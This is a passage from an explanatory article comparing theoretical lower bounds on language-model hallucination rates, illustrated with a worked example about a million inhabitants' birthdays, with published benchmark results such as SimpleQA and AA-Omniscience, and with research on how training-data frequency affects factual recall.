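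Raw capacity was probably not the limit either. Identifying one of the 32,768 entities takes at most 15 bits, so the answers to all 24,704 arbitrary facts take at most about 371,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest model could hold 1.3 million bits. Xu and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative and say they didn't measure the three parts of the retained information.

None of these studies measures what share of a deployed model's memory holds arbitrary facts, and the bounds are very sensitive to this share. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits and has to recognise 5 billion arbitrary facts. If training gives these facts 1% of the memory, each fact gets 4 bits, and the lowest false-positive rate at full recall is 6.25%. With 0.1% of the memory, each gets 0.4 bits, and the minimum is 76%. With 10%, each gets 40 bits, and the minimum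 is practically zero.

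## One set of facts put through all the bounds

Suppose a country has a million inhabitants, whose birthdays are spread evenly over 365 dates. A model's training data consist of 1.61 million sentences, each giving the correct birthday of an inhabitant picked at random. On average, these sentences cover 800,000 people, 322,000 of them exactly once. The singleton rate is therefore 322,000 out of 1.61 million, or 20%, which equals the share of inhabitants missing from the data. After training, the model retains 4 bits for each birthday it has seen, or 3.2 million bits in total. Users ask about every inhabitant equally often.

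| Bound | What it limits | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing floor | Wrong dates, as a share of all million people | 19.9% |
| Singleton theorem | False responses from a calibrated model | 20% before corrections, 9.9% after |
| Coverage-compression bound | Wrong dates, as a share of all million people | 53.2% |
| Membership theorem | False claims accepted, as a share of all false claims about people in the data | 6.25% |

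The guessing floor covers only the 200,000 people missing from the data. A model that must give a date for each of them gets roughly 550 right and the rest wrong.

The singleton theorem starts from nearly the same number. With 1.61 million examples, the formula that Kalai and his co-authors published in 2025 subtracts 10.1 percentage points, almost all of it for sampling error. The tighter version of their proof gives a bound of about 17%. Any miscalibration lowers these bounds further. Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem gives no bound here, because its correction for the small number of false dates per person exceeds 20 points even at 90% confidence.

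The coverage-compression bound of Wang and colleagues also covers errors on birthdays the model has seen. At 4 bits per birthday, the model gets at least 41.5% of these wrong, or 332,000. Adding the 199,000 errors from guessing gives a total of about 532,000.

The membership theorem of Guo and Li assumes a closed world, so it applies most naturally to the 800,000 people in the data. Their birthdays allow 291.2 million possible false claims. A model that accepts every true claim must also accept at least about 1 in 16 of these, or 18.2 million, which is about 23 false dates for each true one. If the model is also given the fact that everyone has exactly one birthday, the minimum falls slightly to 6.0%, or about 22 false dates for each true one.

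### Why the figures differ

The model with the lowest percentage in the table is wrong most of the time when it accepts a claim, because false claims outnumber true ones by 364 to 1. On a test with equal numbers of true claims and random false ones, 94% of the claims it accepts would be true. A false-positive rate is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an accepted claim unless one also knows how common true claims are.

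A model must also use its memory differently to reach the minimum for wrong answers than to reach the minimum for false acceptances. The next table shows three ways to use 4 bits per birthday for the people in the training data. In the second row, the model also has a list of the people whose dates it has stored, which does not count toward the 4 bits.

| What the model retains | Wrong when it must give one date | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
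|---|---|---|---|
| One date per person, from the best code | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0.11% |
| Exact dates for 47% of people | 52.9% | 47% | 0% |
| For each person, a sixteenth of the year that contains the birthday | 95.6% | 100% | 6.0% |

No single model reaches both minimums. The best code for giving answers misses many true claims, and the model that recognises every true claim is almost useless for giving answers. One therefore can't convert the 6.25% into the 53.2% or add the two.

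The guessing floor and the coverage-compression bound can't be added together either, because the second already includes the first. When several lower bounds apply to the same error rate, the rate must be at least the highest of them. A model that always answers and retains 4 bits per birthday therefore has an error rate of at least 53.2%. This remains the minimum if the model is also calibrated, because the singleton theorem gives a bound of only 9.9%.

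Calibration can make the effect of limited memory worse. The algorithm that nearly reaches the singleton theorem's minimum memorises every training answer, which takes 8.51 bits per birthday. With 4 bits, a calibrated model could store 47% of the dates exactly and spread its probability evenly over all dates for everyone else. It would then answer wrongly 62.2% of the time. The general theorem from the same 2025 paper does account for these extra errors. The model misjudges 31% of the items in the true-or-false test, so the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 61.9%.

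### What each theorem assumes

| | Guessing floor | Singleton theorem | Coverage-compression bound | Membership theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of facts | Unseen answers equally likely | Answers random and independent | Answers random and independent | True claims a random, very small share of all claims |
| All facts seen in training | No | No | No | Yes |
| Questions in training and use | May differ if the unseen share in use is known | Same distribution | Training covers a random selection, and users ask all questions equally often | Every false claim counts equally |
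| Calibration | Not needed | Needed, or the gap is subtracted | Not needed | Not needed |
| Forced answers | Yes | No, but abstaining can widen the calibration gap | Yes | The model scores, accepts or rejects every claim |
| Memory limit | None | None | Bits for answers, with a free list of the questions seen | Bits of information about which claims are true |

The membership theorem is the only one that assumes the model has seen everything. If we apply it to all one million people, the true birthdays of the 200,000 missing people count as false claims. The model should reject them under the closed-world rule, but it accepts 12,500 by chance. Measured against the actual birthdays, the model's recall is about 81% instead of 100%.

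### Dropping the assumptions

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows which lower bounds depend on that feature. The last column gives the lowest false-positive rate at full recall for a model that knows each person has only one birthday.

| Change | Guessing floor | Coverage-compression bound | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 53.2% | 6.0% |
| Training covers everyone, with the same total memory | 0% | 50.7% | 10.6% |
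| 8.51 bits for each birthday seen | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0% |
| The inhabitants are 500,000 pairs of twins | 4.0% | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Users ask only about people in the training data | 0% | 41.5% | 6.0% |

In this example, adding the missing birthdays to the training data barely helps if the model's memory doesn't grow. The model no longer has to guess birthdays it never saw, but it now has only 3.2 bits to store each birthday. Increasing the memory helps much more.

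The twins' birthdays aren't independent facts. If the model knows who is whose twin, it lacks a birthday only when both twins are missing from the data, which happens to 4% of pairs. It also has fewer distinct dates to store, so its 3.2 million bits come to 6.7 bits per date. The singleton rate for individual people is still 20%, but it no longer measures what the model can't know. Counting each pair as one fact gives the right singleton rate of 4%.

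Giving up calibration removes the singleton floor and leaves the other three unchanged. Letting the model abstain removes the guessing floor and the singleton floor. It also lets a model with limited memory avoid all false answers, but only if it answers few questions. With 3.2 million bits, it can give correct dates for at most about 376,000 people and must say "I don't know" about everyone else.

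### Looking the answers up

Retrieval lets a model consult an external store, such as a database or the web, before it answers. Guo and Li note that the model's own memory is then no longer the limiting factor. If the store holds only the 800,000 birthdays from the training data, the coverage-compression floor falls from 53.2% to 19.9%, because the model still has to guess the other 200,000. If the store holds all one million, the floor falls to zero. In both cases, the model can check whether the store has a record for a person, so a model that may abstain doesn't have to use its own memory to store a list of the people it knows.

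These figures assume that the search always works. Shi and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof that retrieval can eliminate hallucinations. They model the external source as an oracle and define the truth as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that repeats the oracle is right by definition. The proof therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate of an actual search engine.

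Shi and colleagues also argue that if users keep asking for the same fact, training it into the model eventually takes fewer resources than looking it up each time. That may be true of computation, but in a model whose memory is already full, storing the new fact would leave less room for the old ones.

Retrieval also introduces errors. The store may be wrong or out of date, and a search may return the record of someone else with the same name. Mohsin and colleagues list noisy ranking of search results, drift from the meaning of the question, and a weak connection between the retrieved text and the answer as other sources of error. They also argue that retrieving more text lowers its mutual information with the right answer.

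A model can get the answer wrong even with the right record in the prompt. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) studies answers that contradict or ignore information in the prompt. If a search finds the right record 95% of the time and the model then reports the date correctly 98% of the time, about 7% of its answers are wrong.

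Models may have a separate capacity limit for information in long prompts. Wang and colleagues apply their formula to a hypothetical working memory of 320 bits. With ten possible answers per fact, the minimum error rate is 1.1% for 100 facts in the prompt and 65.3% for 1,000. In their tests, language models made more errors as the number of facts in the prompt grew. The questions were worded differently from the facts, which were near the middle of the prompt. Wang and colleagues present this use of the formula as an analogy because they have no measurement of a model's working memory in bits.

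### Proofs that some error must occur

Another group of results uses computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and can't do. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli count any difference between a model's output and a computable true answer as a hallucination. Their first theorem uses the same diagonal argument as Mohsin and colleagues, defining the true answers so that every model in a list gets at least one wrong. A stronger version makes the right answer to the nth question differ from the answers of the first n models. The first model is then wrong on every question, the second on every question from the second onwards, and so on.

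This proves that no model is right in every possible world. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world either, but that conclusion needs a further argument, because the truth in their proof depends on the models. In the birthday example the truth is fixed, and a table of a million dates is a computable function. Some model therefore answers every question correctly, so the computability argument gives a lower bound of zero.

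The same paper applies more directly to questions that take too long to compute. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can't list all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them. More training data wouldn't change this. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli exempt models that never answer, and say their theorem doesn't cover models with access to external knowledge.

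Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains the errors people see in practice. They strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. However, infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. If users ask question number i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, the questions after the twentieth together make up about one in a million queries.

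They then prove that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, some training method makes the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough data. The data must contain only correct answers, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as the questions the model is later asked. The proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every short question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else.

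In the birthday example, such a program would lack 20% of the answers after 1.61 million training sentences, 1% after 4.6 million and 0.01% after 9.2 million. This is compatible with the guessing floor because the floor applies to a given training set, whereas Suzuki and colleagues let the training set grow. Their program also has unlimited memory. If the memory stays at 3.2 million bits, the error rate for forced answers is at least 50.7%, however large the training set.

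The program also needs far more data when the questions can be any text. The amount grows exponentially with the length of the questions it has to cover, and there are about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount can be huge, but show that no method can do much better in the worst case. They also show that nobody can know in advance how much data is enough without some limit on how often long questions occur. Patterns in real language could reduce the amount, but Suzuki and colleagues deliberately assume none so that their reply covers the same cases as the theorem they are answering.

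Suzuki and colleagues' reply succeeds against the computability argument, but it doesn't refute the bounds in the first table. They set aside Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a result about differences between the training distribution and the real world, but the theorem assumes the two are the same and derives its lower bound from the finite size of the training sample.

### Language generation in the limit

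A third approach, language generation in the limit, uses neither a finite sample nor a probability distribution. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced it in 2024. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all true statements of some kind. An adversary picks one language from a collection that the algorithm knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from the language that the adversary hasn't yet shown. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

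Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every countable collection, one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This includes any collection in which each language has a finite description. The long-run hallucination rate is then zero, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the errors continue, so it implies nothing about a model's first million answers.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow infinitely many errors and ask what share of the outputs must be wrong in the long run. Some collections can be generated only with infinitely many errors, though these errors can become ever rarer. For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection for which that is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. In the worst collections, the adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever producing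 a correct string. All these collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include all their members.

Birthdays are a worst case if there are infinitely many people and any assignment of dates is possible. Whenever the algorithm names a date for someone new, the adversary can give that person a different birthday and reveal it before the algorithm has tried many other dates. Once the adversary has revealed someone's birthday, every new claim about it is false. Since the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can plan all of this in advance, and the hallucination rate is 100%.

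This 100% is close to the 99.7% error rate for guessing a stranger's birthday, but the 99.7% is an average over random birthdays, while the 100% holds against an adversary that chooses the worst ones. Neither figure is comparable with the 20% from the singleton theorem, because a calibrated model may repeat facts from its training data and be right each time, whereas an algorithm in this theory must always produce something the adversary hasn't shown.

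Panigrahi and colleagues also define the hallucination rate over all outputs, including repeats. An algorithm may repeat a correct string until the adversary reveals it. If it produces each correct string 99 times and then one new false string, its hallucination rate is 1%, but half of its distinct strings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that may not repeat themselves, and again find that for every rate above zero, some collection has that rate as its lowest possible.

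## Measured hallucination rates against the bounds

Developers and independent testers measure hallucination by asking models factual questions with short, easily checked answers. One widely used set is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. It has 4,326 questions, including one about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Another language model grades each response as right, wrong or not attempted.

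### SimpleQA with and without a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all the questions to four models from different companies. They used default settings, and their article mentions no web search in this test. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the first counted as its answer, and otherwise the model abstained.

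The article gives two average scores for each model. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The other score also subtracts a point for every false answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share of false answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43, so it answered 28% of the questions falsely. The table gives this share for all four models, with arrows showing the effect of the check.

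| Model | Right | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

All figures are shares of the 4,326 questions, and rounding may shift the last two columns by a percentage point or so.

The check works because guesses vary. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday at random, two guesses have a 1 in 365 chance of matching. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time passes the check, so most of the remaining false answers are probably ones the model repeats. Limited memory can produce such errors, since a lossy code returns the same wrong answer each time. A mistake in the training text can also produce them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these causes.

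The check also removes some right answers, because a model may be right on one attempt and wrong on the other. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 percentage points of false answers and 10 points of right ones. For GPT-5, it removed 30 points of false answers and 7 points of right ones. The check lowers the accuracy of all four models, but it raises their scores if the scoring subtracts as much for a false answer as it adds for a right one.

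### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Accuracy scores "I don't know" the same as a false answer, so by Chow's rule a model gets its highest expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any right-or-wrong grading that gives abstentions no credit. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench offers any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions could give "I don't know" only 3 or 4 points out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, while a response with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

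Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports a calibration error based on models' stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question falsely while reporting 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

A comparison of two small OpenAI models shows how much the scoring rule matters. The experimenters first asked each model the SimpleQA questions alone, then added an instruction to make its best guess if unsure.

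| Model and instruction | Right | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini is more accurate, although it gives almost four times as many false answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. The instruction to guess made it answer about another 62% of the questions, which added roughly 6 points of right answers and 56 points of false ones. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right about 9% of the time on the questions it had skipped. That is poor but well above 1 in 365, so the model had some evidence about many of the answers it withheld.

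These rates also vary between test runs. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues cited figures from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5-mini's thinking version, which abstained on 52% of the questions and gave false answers to 26%.

Exams have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the deduction in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In general, if an abstention earns t points, the incentives are the same as with a penalty of

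L = t/(1 − t)

for each false answer and zero for abstaining. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

The four models from the main experiment abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so a model that answered nothing would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were false, although the prompt had told it to answer only when at least 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were false.

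With open rubrics, the consistency check raised every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the experimenters instead asked the model to pick the better of its two responses, and accuracy rose by one or two points. Developers could therefore adopt the method without sacrificing their headline score. Just telling Claude Opus 4.5 that errors carry no penalty raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so it could answer more questions than its accuracy without that instruction suggested.

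Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model may adjust to the penalties in an exam and still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, in ordinary conversation.

### Newer models and different denominators

More recent results look much better, but they often use a different denominator for the rate of false answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of false ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark came out in November 2025, and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

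The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, is 54. This edition leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so comparing 54 with the best score on the earlier edition understates the improvement.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of false answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. It thus measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a right one. Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and w the share it answers falsely. Then

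main score = 100 × (c − w)

hallucination rate = w/(1 − c)

Any two of the published figures are enough to calculate the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%.

| Model | Right, of all questions | False, of all questions | False, of responses that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
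| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions but gives far fewer false answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its main score isn't among the top three, so by the same formulas it must answer fewer than half of the questions correctly. The benchmark measures factual recall, and its description doesn't mention a search tool.

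With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned something. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and 20% falsely, and abstains on the other 40%. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to half of the questions it used to skip, the rate becomes 20/40, or 50%, although it gives exactly as many false answers as before. A model can also achieve a low rate without knowing many facts. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the first edition was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost never gave a false answer when it lacked the right one.

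SimpleQA has a successor too. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions, after finding wrong answer keys, near-duplicates and an uneven choice of topics in the original. They built it to test parametric knowledge, meaning what a model knows without looking anything up. Their headline figure is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share right among all questions and the share right among attempted questions. If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share c of all questions right, this works out as

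F1 = 2c/(1 + a)

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 55.6%. A model with that score would be wrong on 44% of all the questions if it attempted every one, but on only 8% if it attempted half. The F1 score alone therefore can't be compared with a bound on false answers.

The research institute Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports simple accuracy. In August 2026 it began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that abstention had varied widely. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Haiku 4.5 could therefore have answered at most 18% of the questions falsely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 98%. Among the models that Epoch AI tested again, the new instruction lowered the average abstention rate from 15% to under 1%. One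 minus accuracy is now almost equal to the error rate when models must answer every question, which is the quantity that the guessing floor and the coverage-compression bound limit.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people. Without web search or other tools, the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and gave false answers to the remaining 27%. False answers therefore made up 68% of the questions it didn't get right. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers but also more false ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

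### Why these rates don't test the bounds

A measured rate can conflict with a lower bound only if it falls below that bound. If Fable 5.1 answers 22% of the questions falsely, that result is compatible with a bound of 20%, a bound of 1% or no bound. Finding a conflict would require knowing the bound for these questions and this model.

Measured hallucination rates are hard to compare with the bounds partly because of how benchmark questions are chosen. SimpleQA consists of questions selected because they were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering of the verified set kept some that were difficult for three newer models. Suppose a model errs on 500 of 10,000 ordinary questions, a rate of 5%. If a benchmark keeps only the 1,000 questions that an older model got wrong, and 400 of the new model's errors are among them, its error rate on the benchmark is 40%. The singleton theorem assumes that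 questions occur as often in use as in training, so it would apply to the 5% rate. The guessing floor applies to any selection of questions, but calculating it requires knowing how many of them are unseen.

Developers of leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count singletons. Even a singleton rate for the whole corpus wouldn't be enough, because the rate for vice-presidential terms may differ greatly from the rate for birthdays in obituaries.

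The memory bounds can't be tested against measured error rates, because nobody has measured how many bits a deployed model retains about the facts in a benchmark. Any error rate is compatible with the coverage-compression bound for some number of bits. Inferring the bits from the error rate and then using them to calculate the floor doesn't test the bound, because the floor will always equal the error rate.

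Calibration is also unknown. Suppose the singleton rate for the SimpleQA questions were 40% and the corrections other than the calibration gap δ were negligible. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate of 20.8% on the bare questions would then be well below the main term, but it would not contradict the bound if δ were at least 19.2 percentage points. A gap that large is plausible for a model that abstains on 63% of questions that training text would normally answer. When instructed to guess, the same model has a rate of 76.7%, well above 40%. Its stored facts are the same in both cases, so neither result shows whether 40% is the right lower bound.

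Mistakes in the benchmark matter more as models improve. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, even a model that knows everything will appear to give false answers 3% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's inferred rate is about that size, between 2% and 4% of all questions. The grader may also misread a response.

Leaked answers have the opposite effect on the rate. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data included SimpleQA Verified. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions, so its staff can compare scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. There is therefore little sign that models have learned the public answers, though the scores are still not a test of a bound.

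### How often a fact appears in training

Some research teams have published both their models and their training text, so anyone can search the text and check whether the models do worse on facts that appear in it less often.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and co-authors took two sets of trivia and search questions and counted the training documents that mention both a question's main subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions with ten such documents and over 55% of those with ten thousand.

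Kandpal and co-authors found that people did best on questions with few relevant training documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder or worse written. They also tested whether removing relevant documents lowers accuracy by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The retrained model was less accurate on questions that had lost many documents.

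A fact in ten documents isn't a singleton, so the model had at least a chance to learn it. If BLOOM failed on about three-quarters of such questions, the missing-mass bound doesn't cover most of those errors. They fit better with experiments on synthetic biographies, where models needed hundreds of repetitions to retain a fact. The document counts are rough, though, because a document can mention Barack Obama and Honolulu without saying that he was born there. Ten documents may therefore contain the fact only a few times or not at all.

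Mallen, Asai and co-authors (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a cruder measure that also works for closed models. They rated the popularity of each question's subject in PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by its Wikipedia page views. Models were much less accurate on unpopular subjects, where retrieval helped most. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Page views indicate roughly how much people write about a subject, but they can't show whether a particular fact appears once in a training corpus or not at all.

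*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2025) examined which tasks depend on frequency in the training data, using the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. It searched the corpus for pairs of related phrases, one from each task's input and one from its expected output, and compared their frequency with the probabilities that the models gave to the outputs. The connection was strongest for factual questions, where it grew with model size. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced outputs that differed more from the corpus. These results support the distinction between arbitrary facts and rules, which all the bounds rely on, although the study wasn't designed to test the bounds.

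Merullo, Smith and co-authors (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined the internal representations of two open models, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. They found that models represent a relation such as "capital of" in a particularly simple form once its subjects and objects have appeared together often enough, at least one or two thousand times depending on the model. They could use such internal measurements to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training data. This could help with models whose weights are public but whose training data aren't, though it is unlikely to help with singletons, because a pattern that becomes reliable only after a thousand occurrences can hardly distinguish one occurrence from none.

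All these studies support the claim that models make more errors on rarely mentioned facts. They don't give a number to compare with a lower bound, because they count co-occurrences or page views instead of statements of the fact. Most also report accuracy, which gives the rate of false answers only if the model always answers. Miao and Kearns, Wang and colleagues, and Guo and Li avoided the counting problem by inventing the facts or listing them in advance, but then the facts didn't come from ordinary text.

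### What a direct test would have to measure

Each bound needs different measurements in addition to the error rate.

| Bound | What a test has to establish |
|---|---|
| Guessing floor | The share of test questions whose answers the training data don't reveal, and the number of equally likely answers |
| Singleton theorem | How many training examples state each fact, and the calibration gap δ |
| Coverage-compression bound | A limit on the bits retained about the answers, obtained without using the model's accuracy |
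| Membership theorem | Acceptance rates for true and false claims, and a separate limit on the bits about which claims are true |

To compare a model's measured error rate with the bound from the singleton theorem, researchers would start with an open corpus and one kind of fact, such as dates of birth. They would have to find every sentence that states such a date, in any wording, and draw test questions at random in proportion to how often they come up in the training text. Selecting only difficult questions would invalidate the comparison.

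To use the Good-Turing estimate, the researchers would have to count republished text as one example. If five websites republish an obituary, a simple count gives five mentions, although the corpus contains only one independent report. If this happened to every obituary, there would be no singletons, and the estimate would be zero even though the next obituary would probably be about someone new.

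They would also have to test the base model, before post-training. With 10,000 answers from the model and 10,000 examples held back from training, their estimate of δ should usually be accurate to within about one percentage point.

We would still learn little from a single comparison with the floor if the model's error rate were far above it. Training the same model on random parts of the corpus would be more informative. In the imaginary country with a million inhabitants, 1.61 million sentences leave 20% of birthdays unseen. A random half of those sentences leaves 45% unseen and raises the singleton rate to 45%. A calibrated model should then give false answers at least about 45% of the time, minus corrections. If its rate stayed at 30%, the model would be getting information that the theorem assumes it doesn't have, perhaps from a pattern in the dates or from text left out of the count.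 Random halves preserve the assumption of independent draws, which deleting selected facts would not. The corpus would need tens of millions of relevant examples to keep the sampling correction down to a few percentage points.

The memory bound needs a limit on B that doesn't depend on the answers. One way to get one is to freeze a pretrained model, teach it random facts through a small trainable add-on, and store the add-on in a file of known size. A file of 8,000 bits can hold at most 8,000 bits of information about the facts, however the add-on is trained. If the facts are 10,000 random digits, that is at most 0.8 bits per digit on average, and the minimum error rate with forced answers is about 48%. A lower measured rate would mean that information about the digits reached the model some other way, while a rate of 85% would mean that the model uses the available memory poorly.

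The adapters in Wang and colleagues' experiments were far too large for their file size to force any errors. That would require a much smaller adapter or several hundred times as many facts.

For the membership theorem, researchers could use the same kind of file but ask the model to accept or reject claims, drawing the false ones at random from a complete list. They would report recall along with the false-positive rate, because a model can lower its false-positive rate simply by accepting fewer claims.

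When researchers test a model with questions, they should ask each question twice, once with permission to abstain and once without, and publish the shares of right answers, false answers and abstentions. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether a fall in false answers came with more right answers or only with more abstentions.
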